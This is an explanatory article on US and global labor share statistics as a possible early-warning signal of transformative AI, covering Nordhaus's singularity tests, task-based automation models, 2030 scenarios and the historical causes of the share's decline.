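# Labor share statistics as an early warning signal of transformative automation

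## What is the labor share, and why watch it for signs of transformative AI?

The labor share is the fraction of an economy's income that goes to workers as wages, salaries and benefits. The rest is the capital share, which consists of profit, interest, rent and depreciation (the allowance for buildings and machines wearing out). Economists have long used this split to study inequality and bargaining power, and some have recently begun to watch it as a possible early sign of transformative AI.

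*Tracking the economic singularity*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, defines transformative AI as an economic transformation at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution that unfolds in far less time. Its main example is an economy in which a shortage of labor no longer limits output. Firms in such an economy would spend on machines and software rather than on pay, so the labor share would drop sharply. If the drop began while people still did most of the work, the statistic could give early warning of the transformation. But it is unclear whether the drop would begin that early, or whether anyone could distinguish it from drops with other causes.

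### A two-firm economy

Suppose a farm grows wheat and sells it to a bakery for $40, and the bakery sells bread to households for $100. To avoid counting the wheat twice, economists add up each firm's value added, meaning its sales minus what it bought from other firms. That is $40 at the farm and $60 at the bakery, so the gross domestic product (GDP) of this economy is $100. The farm pays its workers $25 and the bakery pays $35. Then:

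labor share = labor compensation / value added = (25 + 35) / 100 = 60 percent

The remaining $40 goes to the owners of the land, the ovens and the two businesses, so the capital share is 40 percent. The two shares always sum to 100 percent because every dollar of value added is somebody's income, and statisticians assign to capital whatever they don't count as labor income.

Suppose the bakery now installs automatic ovens, raising value added to $150 and total pay to $66. Workers earn 10 percent more than before, but their share has fallen to 44 percent. A falling labor share means that other income is growing faster than pay, not necessarily that pay is falling.

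### Why the published figures differ

The US labor share figure that newspapers quote most often comes from *Productivity and Costs* (2026), a quarterly release from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). It covers the nonfarm business sector, about 76 percent of GDP, and leaves out farms, government, nonprofit institutions and households, including the rent that homeowners implicitly pay themselves. The BLS adds an estimate for the self-employed to employees' compensation, assuming that they earn as much per hour as employees in the same sector. By this measure, the labor share was 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, which the BLS reports as the lowest since the series began in 1947.

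A simpler measure divides employees' compensation by gross domestic income, which is GDP added up from the income side. This share was 49.6 percent in the same quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), and 2026 is on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which it stays below half. It is lower relative to the BLS figure because the denominator includes all the income of the self-employed, none of which counts in the numerator, and homeowners' implicit rent, nearly all of which is capital income. Including government raises the share, since most of government's measured value added is pay.

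Many economic models start from a labor share of 60 percent, a round number from an older range that matches neither series today. According to EconoTimes in *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in a November speech that the share stayed between 60 and 65 percent from the Second World War until it began to fall in 2001.

These levels are not interchangeable. If someone compares 60 with 49.6, part of the fall they see comes from a change of definition. Headlines add to the confusion. The title of Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, refers to national income, but the chart shows the BLS nonfarm business series, which leaves out about a quarter of GDP.

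### Kaldor's fact

In 1961 the economist Nicholas Kaldor listed several "stylized facts" that he thought any theory of growth should explain. One was that the shares of wages and profits in national income stay roughly constant over long periods.

Labor's share of income stayed roughly stable over a century of industrial growth, even as the amount of machinery per worker multiplied many times. This is surprising because such a large change could have made the machinery owners' share much larger or much smaller. For the shares to stay stable, hourly pay has to rise about as fast as hourly output. Economists built this stability into their standard model of production, the Cobb-Douglas function. In that model, when capital becomes more plentiful relative to labor, its relative price falls in exact proportion, which keeps both shares constant.

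Electrification, motor vehicles and early computers all replaced a great deal of human work without sending the labor share towards zero. It would be striking if a new technology did so, because that technology would differ in kind from the earlier ones.

But the labor share was only ever loosely constant, and it has become less so. In Phillips's chart, the BLS series falls from 66.2 percent in late 1960 to 53.7 percent in early 2026. It was already around 54 to 57 percent by the 2010s, before the current generation of AI systems existed. Anyone watching for a break today is therefore looking for a change in an existing downward trend.

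### Nordhaus's six tests

The best-known proposal to use income shares as a diagnostic is *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), by the economist William Nordhaus. He defined a "singularity" as a boundary after which improvements in computing and AI cascade through the economy and growth accelerates sharply. To date it, he used the point when growth passes 20 percent a year. He wanted tests that would let economists keep what he called, in the paper's 2017 revision, "a running scoreboard".

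His argument for watching the capital share runs through a small growth model. Output Y depends on information capital K (computers and software), the productivity A of that capital, and labor L, which stands in for every other input. The growth rate of output is then

g(Y) = α [g(A) + g(K)] + (1 − α) g(L)

where α is the percentage by which output rises when effective capital, A times K, rises by 1 percent. Nobody can observe α directly. In a perfectly competitive economy, however, it equals capital's share of income, which statisticians do publish.

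As computing improves, the change in the capital share, α, depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms switch between two inputs when their relative prices change. If the elasticity is below one, extra computing is of little use without extra people, so α shrinks as computing gets cheaper, and output per person eventually stops growing. If it is above one, firms keep shifting towards the input that keeps improving, and α climbs towards one. Growth then depends on capital alone, which the economy can produce, unlike labor. More output buys more capital, which yields more output, and the growth rate rises without limit, which is the singularity in this model.

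Nordhaus ran a simulation with a fixed labor force, capital that becomes 10 percent more productive each year, and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years, and it crosses the 20 percent threshold at about the time capital's share passes 80 percent and labor's falls below 20. By year 80, wages are growing by 200 percent a year, because output grows faster than labor's share of it shrinks.

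The shift takes so long because an elasticity of 1.25 is only a little above one. In the usual version of such a model, the ratio of capital income to labor income rises with effective capital per worker raised to the power (1.25 − 1)/1.25, or one fifth. Raising capital's share of income from 40% to 80% multiplies that ratio by six, so effective capital per worker has to grow by a factor of 6 to the fifth power, or nearly 7,800.

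Here are the six tests, with the results that Nordhaus reported in 2017 from US data running to about 2015:

| What to look at | Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution between capital and labor | Elasticity above one | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Negative |
| Capital's share of income | Rising | Positive, but 80 percent only around 2100 |
| Capital relative to output | Rising ever faster | Negative |
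| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising | Positive, but more than a century away |
| Productivity gains missing from the statistics | Productivity accelerating outside information technology | Negative |

Nordhaus reached the date of 2100, give or take 20 years, by projecting that capital's share would keep rising at the same pace as it had since 2000, close to half a percentage point a year, until it reached 80 percent. He concluded in 2015 that the singularity is not near, and he kept that conclusion when the paper appeared in a journal in 2021.

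He was cautious about the capital share result even though he scored it as positive. He measured capital income as all income other than labor compensation, so it included depreciation, mineral royalties and some labor income of the self-employed. He thought the measured rise was probably an upper bound on the true one. He said economists did not understand why the share had risen well enough to link the rise to better computers.

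I think most readers will see the straight line as a bigger problem, because it assumes a constant rate of change when the hypothesis under test is that change will speed up. New data also barely change such a projection. With the BLS figure for late 2026, which leaves 47.3 percent for capital, and the same slope of 0.47 points a year, capital's share still reaches 80 percent in the 2090s.

A commenter in a forum thread about *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* objected to the whole approach for a related reason, arguing that Nordhaus had run statistics on historical data that could not contain any sign of a singularity. If machine intelligence starts to improve itself once it crosses some threshold, the commenter argued, the effect is "almost by definition invisible in present data", and the economic figures look unusual only afterwards. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Against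 GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* similarly argues that gross world product is only tenuously and noisily connected to what AI forecasters care about.

This criticism of the verdict seems right, because slow trends up to 2015 are weak evidence against a sudden change later. It is a less convincing reason to ignore the series from now on, because it assumes that company payrolls won't change before the decisive step. If firms instead automate one kind of work after another for years before growth takes off, income shares should move during those years. Nordhaus expected something like this. He wrote that a world in which all income goes to the owners of capital was far off and "will flash warning signals", so that people would have time to think about how to organize such a society.

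### What an early warning needs

A leading indicator is a statistical series that moves before the event it is meant to signal, much as a smoke alarm goes off before a fire has spread. A lagging indicator moves after the event.

The labor share will nearly always lag the invention of a system that could do most jobs, because it records who received income and can't move until firms have put machines to work and changed what they pay for. If adoption takes years, it could still change before the whole economy is transformed.

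A false alarm is a reading that looks like the signal but has another cause, as when burnt toast sets off a smoke alarm. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a reading points to an event. It is the probability of the reading if the event is happening, divided by its probability if not. If an alarm rings on 90 percent of nights with a fire and on 1 percent of nights without one, the ratio is 90. But if a fire breaks out on only one night in 10,000, a ringing alarm makes fire about 90 times more likely and the chance of fire is still a little under 1 percent.

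A fall in the labor share is evidence of transformative AI only to the extent that the fall is more probable if such AI is on its way than if it is not. The labor share has drifted downwards since 2001 and will set record lows now and then with or without AI, so a new record low is weak evidence. A fall much faster than the old drift would be stronger evidence. The risk of false alarms is one reason the Stanford lab tracks a collection of indicators rather than relying on the capital share alone.

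An early warning signal has to be published promptly and change little when revised. The labor share does fairly well on both counts. The BLS published its figure for the second quarter of 2026, 52.9 percent, on August 6, five weeks after the quarter ended. *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026) later gave the revised figure of 52.8 percent. But the data used to calculate the labor share can be revised by more than that. For the third quarter, the BLS first estimated that productivity had grown at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, then raised this to 4.9 percent. It did so mostly because it had revised output upward, and output is the denominator of the labor share. Anyone interpreting a change of a few tenths of a point in a single quarter therefore has to wait for the revisions.

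## Would broadly capable AI lower the labor share, and how soon?

In almost every standard model, the labor share falls far below anything on record if AI can do nearly all work more cheaply than people. AI that can do only part of the work has a smaller and less certain effect, and could even raise the share if people are still needed for the rest. The timing of a fall depends mostly on how fast firms automate tasks. In the most detailed scenarios so far, nearly all of the fall comes after 2027.

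Nordhaus's growth model had only two inputs, capital and labor, so its predictions depended on whether the elasticity of substitution between them was above one. Most newer work instead uses a task model, in which the economy produces output by completing many tasks, each done by either people or machines. Capital's share can then rise even when buyers find it hard to substitute one task for another, because machines take over tasks that people used to do.

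### Automating a single task

Suppose that out of every $100 of income, $40 pays for tasks that machines do and $60 pays for ten tasks that people do, at $6 each, so the labor share is 60 percent. Suppose also that the elasticity of substitution across tasks is 0.5. If the price of one task falls by 10 percent relative to the others, firms use only about 5 percent more of it, so they spend less on it.

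Now a machine becomes able to do one of the ten tasks for slightly less than a worker costs. Firms switch to the machine, and the $6 they used to pay workers for the task goes to the machine's owner. The labor share drops to 54 percent, even though the machine saves firms almost nothing.

Then the machine improves until the task costs a quarter of what it used to. Firms use twice as much of it at a quarter of the price, so they spend half as much on it, or $3 out of every $100. The other $3 goes to the nine tasks that people still do. The economy can't make much use of the cheap task without more of the other nine, so firms bid up wages to get them done. The labor share rises to 57 percent. If the machine did its task for free, the share would return to 60 percent.

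In the task model, the labor share falls as soon as a machine takes over a task, but it rises if the machine later gets better at that task.

Two other effects are usually smaller. One is that automation often creates new work for people, such as checking the machine's output. If new human tasks make up for a quarter of the automated task, workers get back another $1.50 and the labor share rises to 58.5 percent.

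The arithmetic so far assumes that firms can rent as much capital as they want at the old price. If investors can't supply capital as fast as firms want it, the rental price will rise, and firms can't easily cut back on capital when the elasticity is below one. A 4 percent rise in the rental price would raise total spending on capital by about 2 percent, lowering the labor share to 57.7 percent.

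### The formula, with numbers

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, put these effects into one equation. Their paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI company Anthropic. For small changes, the labor share s_L moves by

Δ ln s_L ≈ −(1 − ρ)ψmd + (1 − σ)ψmda − (1 − σ)(s_K / s_L) Δ ln r

where Δ ln s_L is roughly the percentage change in the share compared with an economy without AI. The paper counts "task instances", meaning single performances of a task, such as one contract review. These are the inputs for its middle scenario, which it calls "substantial", at the start of 2030:

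| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| m | Fraction of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 0.30 |
| d | Fraction of the instances of those tasks that firms do with AI | 0.40 |
| ψ | Fraction of AI's instances that it does alone, without a worker | 0.75 |
| ρ | New human tasks per automated task | 0.25 |
| a | Productivity gain per instance, in logs | 0.45 |
| σ | Elasticity of substitution across tasks | 0.5 |
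| s_K / s_L | Capital share divided by labor share before AI | 0.4 / 0.6 |
| Δ ln r | Rise in the rental rate of capital | 0.045 |

AI therefore does 0.30 × 0.40, or 12 percent, of all task instances, and it does 9 percent of them without a worker. The three terms are:

- Tasks that move to capital, minus new human tasks: −0.75 × 0.09 = −0.068
- Extra spending on the tasks that people keep: 0.5 × 0.09 × 0.45 = +0.020
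- More expensive capital: −0.5 × (0.4 / 0.6) × 0.045 = −0.015

They add up to about −0.062, which lowers a labor share of 60 percent to 56.4 percent. The full model gives 56.1 percent. The shortcut is less accurate for large changes. In the paper's most extreme scenario, it gives a share of almost 49 percent, while the full model gives 45 percent.

The first two terms contain ψ, so they include only the work that AI does alone. When AI helps a worker finish a task faster and the worker stays on the job, the labor share hardly changes, except through the price of capital. The number of people who use AI at work is therefore a poor guide to how the labor share will change.

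### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues ran the model with three sets of assumptions. They stress that these are not forecasts, and they attach no probabilities to them.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instances done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of those that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
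| Productivity gain per instance, in logs | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Annual GDP growth (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The model starts from the conventional labor share of 60 percent, so anyone comparing its scenarios with published data should use the falls of 0.6, 3.9 and 14.8 percentage points, not the levels.

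In the extreme scenario, GDP is about a third higher than it would have been without AI, and labor's share is about a quarter lower. These changes almost cancel out, so workers as a group earn about the same as they would have without AI, and capital owners receive almost the entire gain.

The paper also includes an August 2026 survey of 10,980 US adults about their expectations for AI, including what it would be able to do and how widely people would use it. When their answers were fed into the model, the median result was a labor share of 57.2 percent in 2030. This is a better measure of public expectations than of the economy, but it does suggest that the substantial scenario isn't far-fetched.

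The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. They all start from the same measurements for mid-2026, when AI affected about 14 percent of work and firms used it for about a tenth of the instances of that work, or around 1.4 percent of all task instances. Each scenario then follows an S-shaped adoption curve, and the curves take a while to separate. Applying the formula to the mid-2026 numbers implies that the labor share has fallen by 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points so far, depending on the scenario's assumptions. Ordinary quarterly movements and data revisions could easily hide a change of that size.

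The results also depend on how quickly investors can supply capital. If they could supply any amount at the old rate of return, the labor share in 2030 would be 57.0 percent in the substantial scenario and 49.1 percent in the extreme one. If capital were much scarcer than the paper mainly assumes, the shares would be 55.1 and 41.2 percent. So about a quarter of the fall in each scenario comes from a temporary shortage of capital, which should ease as companies build more data centers.

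The model may understate or overstate the fall in the labor share. It covers only AI's effects on cognitive work, so a breakthrough in robotics would make the labor share fall further. It also leaves out improvements in machines that were already doing tasks before 2024, which, as with the single machine above, help to hold the labor share up. The paper acknowledges both omissions. The model also assumes competitive markets, so AI companies earn no monopoly profits.

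### If machines could do all the work

A model that stops in 2030 can't settle what happens once machines are able to do everything. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed the theoretical work on this question and updated their review in 2025. Their simplest case is an economy in which machines and people are perfect substitutes:

Y = AK + BL, so that labor share = BL / (AK + BL)

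Here Y is output, K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are how much each machine and each worker produces. L is fixed, but machines can build more machines, so K keeps growing and the labor share tends to zero. Wages don't fall, because each worker still produces and earns B, but the income of the machines' owners grows without limit.

The labor share also tends to zero if machines are good but imperfect substitutes for workers, as in Nordhaus's simulation. Wages then rise quickly, because even a slight need for people becomes valuable when machines are extremely plentiful. But wages can also fall, for example if owners move capital from equipment that makes workers more productive to robots that replace them. Trammell and Korinek therefore treat the collapse of the labor share as a robust result and the effect on wages as an open question.

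In the analysis, scarce land and minerals don't prevent the labor share from falling. If natural resources continue to account for 5 percent of income and technology keeps improving, machines eventually account for the other 95 percent.

They found one exception. Suppose machines can build machines without any help, but making consumer goods still takes both machines and people, with an elasticity of substitution between the two of exactly one. Then the economy grows very fast while the labor share stays constant. They set this case aside because it depends on the elasticity being exactly one. But an elasticity close to one would still keep the share nearly constant for a long time, which would make it less useful as an early warning.

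Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor*, asked how little one has to assume to get a share of zero. They found a short list of conditions that are sufficient together:

- People can accumulate physical capital in proportion to what they invest, whereas skills stay tied to the person who has them.
- Automation is technically feasible in each sector.
- Robots can contribute enough to the production of robot services for those services to replicate themselves.
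- As people get richer, they don't keep shifting their spending towards things that only humans can provide.
- Savers are at least minimally patient.

The fourth condition is probably the easiest to doubt, and a later dispute turns on it.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reached the same endpoint with a task model. He assumed that AI systems can do every kind of work if they get enough computing power, and that computing power grows without bound. The economy can't keep growing without more "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy or food, but it can grow without more "supplementary" work, which may include literature and hospitality. In his model, machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, because otherwise a fixed number of people would limit the rest of the economy. Some supplementary work may stay with humans.

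The cost of running a computer that does the same job then caps a worker's wage, so total labor income has a ceiling while output keeps growing with computing power. The labor share can't exceed human workers' share of total computing power, counting each worker as the amount of computing power needed to do their work.

By Restrepo's own figures, this limit could be far away. He estimates the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and each human brain's at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸. With billions of people, total human capacity is still at least a thousand times larger than that of computers. He argues that computing capacity could one day reach 10⁵⁴, which would make the human contribution negligible. But this result describes only where the economy ends up, without a timeline for getting there.

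### Weak links

The argument that the labor share would hold up uses the same task model and assumes that some tasks remain very hard to automate. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call these tasks "weak links". When the elasticity of substitution across tasks is below one, the scarcest task limits total output. For example, in an economy with unlimited software and a fixed number of electricians, the supply of electricians would limit output.

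The paper studies the US private business sector since 1950. Machines got better at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people got better at theirs, but most of the benefit came from automating more tasks. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they had, 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity (output growth that extra labor and capital don't explain) would have disappeared. These numbers are less reliable than they look, because the paper used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks firms had automated in each year, a measurement the paper itself calls "heroic".

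Jones and Tonetti, crediting earlier work by B. Jones and X. Liu, note that automating more tasks raises capital's share of income, while better machines lower it. These two effects can balance, so income shares can stay constant through a long period of automation. This would help explain Kaldor's fact that income shares are roughly stable over time.

In their simulations, growth rises slowly at first. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but only around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. Jones (2026) similarly argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

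A far more powerful AI would lower the labor share less, as long as it stayed confined to the same tasks. Suppose that in the substantial scenario for 2030, AI does the same 12 percent of task instances but cuts their cost by a factor of 16 instead of by about a third. If the rental rate of capital didn't change, the labor share would return to 60 percent under the exact version of the formula. If capital were as slow to adjust as in the paper's main scenarios, the share would be about 59 percent. Productivity would rise by about 12 percent instead of 3 percent.

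Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, describe the same contrast as a change of regime. While AI remains a tool that needs human direction, human cognitive work keeps a positive share of income, and AI's share shrinks towards zero as AI becomes abundant. Once AI can do all essential tasks on its own, they expect the labor share to fall steeply. An early warning would be useful in the period between, when AI can fully automate some essential tasks but not others.

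These positions conflict less than they seem to. Restrepo assumes that machines will eventually be able to do everything, and Jones and Tonetti ask how long that will take and what happens in the meantime. Someone could accept both and expect the labor share to drift for decades and then collapse.

### Zero, or only very low?

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, applies these ideas to inequality. The economist Thomas Piketty had argued that the wealth of the rich tends to grow faster than everyone else's. The essay argues that he was wrong about the past, because extra capital is worth little without people to use it, so building more of it lowered the return on capital and raised wages. According to the essay, advanced AI and robots would remove this correction, and capital's share of income would rise to 100 percent. Before then, the labor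 share could go up if AI makes the economy hugely productive but some goods still need human labor.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objected that capital's share can rise without reaching 100 percent. For labor's share to reach zero, he argued, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people, or capital must accumulate forever. Accumulation continues only while the return on an additional machine covers depreciation plus the return savers require for waiting. If it falls below that level, accumulation stops, and capital's share might settle at 60, 70 or 80 percent.

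He added that fast progress makes this harder because AI chips lose value quickly as better ones replace them. If chips lose 30 percent of their value each year and savers want a 3 percent return, each new investment has to return 33 percent a year, however much capital there already is.

Albrecht is right that easy substitution doesn't by itself imply a labor share of zero, and that the essay moves too quickly to that conclusion. Two of his arguments are weaker. He says that perfect substitution would make labor worthless, but in the formula Y = AK + BL each worker still produces and earns B, so labor's share falls only as machines multiply. He also points to obsolescence, but chips become obsolete because new ones provide more computing per dollar. If the price of computing falls by 30 percent a year, an investor whose chips keep the same total value has about 43 percent more computing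 power every year. Obsolescence therefore slows the growth of wealth much more than the growth of computing power.

The labor share could also stay above zero if people want some things precisely because a human makes them. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), a follow-up by Trammell, explores this possibility. In its main example, machine-made goods can give a person up to ten units of satisfaction and human services only one, yet the labor share rises towards 100 percent. Once people have plenty of machine-made goods, another one adds almost nothing, while another live concert is worth as much as ever. This challenges the condition on spending in Ray and Mookherjee's list.

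The essay nevertheless concludes that the labor share will probably tend to zero. Human services would compete for people's money with everything else that stays scarce, such as land and beaches, and with contests that people can always spend more to win, such as wars and lawsuits. They would also compete for people's time, since anyone spending an evening at a concert would miss far better machine-made entertainment. These services also start from a small share of the economy, with arts, entertainment and recreation making up 1.1 percent of US GDP today and wages in that sector less than 0.6 percent of GDP.

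Who is right here matters little for an early warning. Even if the labor share settled at 25 percent, it would be less than half of today's, and the fall would be unmistakable long before anyone knew whether it would stop. The disagreement between Restrepo's limit and Jones and Tonetti's slow transition matters more, because it concerns how long the share could stay near its current level.

### A falling share with rising wages

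The bakery's workers earned more after the automatic ovens arrived, even though their share fell. The same can happen across a whole economy, because the average wage equals the labor share multiplied by output per unit of labor.

Autor and Kausik (2026) generalized this result in *Resolving the automation paradox*. Assuming competitive markets and constant returns to scale (doubling all inputs doubles output), they showed that the labor share that maximizes wages depends only on the amount of capital per worker. A lower share gives workers too little of the output, while a higher one means the economy has automated too little and has too little output to share. They estimated that the share was above this level in all twelve industrialized countries they examined, so further automation would raise average wages. They attribute about 16 percent of real wage growth in the United States between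 1954 and 2019 to the falling labor share.

The general point is sound, but the 16 percent figure deserves caution. The calculation uses the logarithm of capital per hour worked, so the figure depends on the units used to measure capital. The paper also notes that the result applies only if technology or investment caused the fall. If companies instead gained market power and kept more of their revenue as profit, a lower labor share would mean lower wages.

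The average wage also doesn't show who gains. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the average wage is 9.7 percent higher than without AI, but wages are 11.5 percent lower in cognitive occupations and 33.6 percent higher in all others. Weak wage growth is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the kind of automation that might show up in the labor share.

### Rapid progress with a flat labor share

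Because the effects of partial automation on the labor share can cancel out, a stable share is weak evidence that AI progress is slow. AI might be improving quickly while firms use it mainly to assist workers, or while it makes a limited set of tasks extremely cheap. It might also transform AI research, which employs few people, well before it transforms most other work.

In one of the models in Trammell and Korinek's review, the labor share stays constant until firms start building robots, so it gives no sign of how close that point is. Firms can use capital either as equipment for workers or as robots that do the same work as people. At first robots cost more than workers, so nobody builds any. As the economy grows, wages rise until robots become worth building, even if robot technology doesn't improve. If the labor share was 60 percent up to that point, it falls to about 43 percent by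 the time capital per worker has doubled.

The labor share then falls gradually, though, because building that much capital takes time. In such an economy, the labor share would provide no warning that full automation was about to become profitable, but it would start to fall while people still earned most of the income.

If the labor share hasn't changed much by the end of 2027, all three scenarios for 2030 will fit the data almost equally well. A share that was still flat in 2030 would be much harder to reconcile with the extreme scenario, in which AI has by then taken over nearly half of today's cognitive work.

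## What has moved the labor share so far?

The US labor share has fallen 13.5 percentage points since its peak in 1960, and about three quarters of that fall came before 2014, long before broadly capable AI. Economists attribute the fall to cheaper machines, industrial robots, imports and weaker unions, among other things, with some evidence for each. But Grossman and Oberfield (2022), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, found that the published estimates easily add up to three or four times the actual fall. So nobody can yet subtract the older causes from the latest figures and treat what remains as the effect of AI.

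### The US record

These are the main turning points in the BLS series for the nonfarm business sector:

| Period | Labor share |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 1960 | 66.2% |
| Before the fall of the early 2000s | about 64% |
| 2013 | about 56% |
| 2020 | about 58% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | about 53.6% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 52.7% |

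The figures for 2013 and 2020 come from Grossman and Oberfield. The 2025 figure follows from the yearly changes in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), which reports that the share fell 1.2 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2025 and 1.6 percent in the year after. These are percentages of the share itself, so the two-year fall is about 1.5 percentage points.

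The rows come from different releases, so small differences between them mean little. For example, in June 2026, CBS News' *This number helps explain why many Americans are down on the economy* put the share for early 2026 at 54.1 percent. By August, the chart in Phillips showed 53.7 percent for the first quarter, probably because of a revision.

The labor share fell by only about 2 points between 1960 and 2000. It then fell by about 8 points by 2013, or 0.6 points a year. After that it declined more slowly, with a jump during the pandemic, until the latest fall began. The latest fall, at about 0.75 points a year, is slightly steeper than the one after 2000 but so far much shorter.

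A lasting decline in the labor share is hard to recognize while it is happening. The economist Timothy Taylor described his experience of this on his blog, Conversable Economist (2024). The share dropped in the early 1980s and partly recovered later in the decade, then dropped in the early 1990s and recovered again. When it dropped in the early 2000s, he once more decided to wait a few years. This time it didn't recover, and settled at around 57 percent instead of 64.

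The BLS series also shows a steeper decline than most alternatives. Karabarbounis (2023), in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, calculated the US share in six ways and found that all six had fallen since 1946, by between 4.5 and 9.3 points after smoothing out short-term movements. The measure closest to the BLS's own fell the most. The median of the six fell by 0.3 points per decade up to 1970, 1.1 points from then to 1995, and 2.2 points from 1996 to 2022. By these measures, the decline sped up gradually over several decades rather than starting suddenly in 2001.

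The decline was also widespread. Karabarbounis compared the average labor share in 20 US industries before and after 2004 and found it lower in 16. It fell by about 12 points in manufacturing, 9 in construction, 7 in retail and 5 in health care. Almost all of the national decline came from falls within industries, so a shift of business from labor-intensive industries to software and finance can't explain it.

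### Other countries

Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman made the global decline famous in 2014, when they estimated that labor's share of world income had fallen by roughly 5 percentage points since 1975. In a later review, Karabarbounis found that the share had fallen in 13 of the 16 largest economies, including China, India, Japan, Germany and Mexico, and risen in Brazil, the United Kingdom and Russia. In the 27 countries with long enough records, which produce about half of world output, the average fall since 1980, weighted by GDP, was 5.9 points.

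The labor share fell less in a larger sample of 57 countries with data from 1995 to 2019. The weighted average decline was 2.6 percentage points, and the share rose by about a point or more in a quarter of the countries. Grossman and Oberfield add that the global decline is still disputed, partly because statistical agencies differ in how they treat housing.

Karabarbounis argues that the labor share is unlikely to have fallen for unrelated reasons in countries as different as India, the United States, Korea and France, so he looks for common causes, above all technology. This is a good argument against purely national explanations. But the British share rose even though British firms could buy the same computers and robots as French ones, so national conditions can evidently outweigh a common cause for decades.

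### Cheaper capital goods

Computers and other equipment have become much cheaper relative to everything else. In the US data that Karabarbounis cites, the quality-adjusted price of computers and electronics fell by 52 percent between 2001 and 2021, while food prices rose by 59 percent. Falling interest rates and corporate taxes have also made capital cheaper to use.

Whether this lowers the labor share depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, the same number that decided the outcome in Nordhaus's model. In the simplest version of Karabarbounis's framework, with competitive markets,

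labor share = 1 − c × R^(1 − σ)

where R is the cost of using a unit of capital, σ is the elasticity, and c is a constant that reflects technology. Suppose capital's share is 35 percent and R falls by a quarter, which is about how much Karabarbounis and Neiman found that the relative price of investment goods had fallen worldwide. With their estimate of σ, 1.25, firms buy so much more capital that its share rises to 37.6 percent, and the labor share falls by 2.6 points. That is about half of the global decline, which matches their own conclusion. If σ is 0.7 instead, firms buy only a little more capital, and the labor share *rises* by 2.9 points.

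Most studies find an elasticity below one, which would rule out this explanation. Grossman and Oberfield have other doubts. Karabarbounis and Neiman estimated the elasticity by comparing countries, but when a country opens up to trade, machines get cheaper and many other things change at the same time. Capital goods also became cheaper between the 1950s and the 1970s, when the labor share was stable. When Andrew Glover and Jacob Short changed how they selected the data, or included changes in interest rates, the relationship between investment prices and labor shares disappeared.

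Karabarbounis replies that studies of individual firms underestimate the elasticity of the whole economy. For example, one firm might use only workers and another only machines. Neither firm can replace workers with machines, but if machines improve, customers move to the second firm and the labor share falls as if substitution were easy. He is right that estimates from single firms can't settle the question. But the example doesn't explain why the correlation across countries is so fragile, and half of the global decline looks like an optimistic estimate.

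### Automation before generative AI

The best-known evidence on automation comes from industrial robots. As Grossman and Oberfield recount, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated each US local labor market's exposure to robots by combining its mix of industries with data on how many robots those industries used in Europe. Wages and employment fell in more exposed places relative to less exposed ones. Places more exposed to other kinds of capital, including computers, showed the opposite pattern, which suggests that robots replace workers in a way most equipment doesn't.

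Acemoglu and Restrepo had no local data on the labor share, but Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues did for Germany. They found that robots did not reduce total local employment, because growth in service jobs offset weaker growth in manufacturing jobs. The labor share still fell in places more exposed to robots, relative to less exposed places. French firms that adopted robots produced more and hired more people, but paid a smaller share of their revenue to workers.

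David Autor and Anna Salomons estimated the effect of automation as a whole on the labor share. As a proxy for automation, they used the productivity growth that each industry shared across rich countries, and they found that labor shares fell more in industries where productivity grew faster. On that basis, they attributed to automation a fall of about 7 percentage points between 1970 and 2007, from a starting average of 67 percent in 19 countries, which would explain most or all of the decline.

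A comparison between industries can show a large effect on the labor share even if there is none in the whole economy. Suppose a technology makes workers in one industry 10 percent more productive, and machines are a poor substitute for workers. If wages don't change, the same work costs the industry less, and it spends a smaller share of its revenue on pay. But if the technology spreads to every industry, firms compete for workers until wages are also 10 percent higher, and the labor share returns to where it started.

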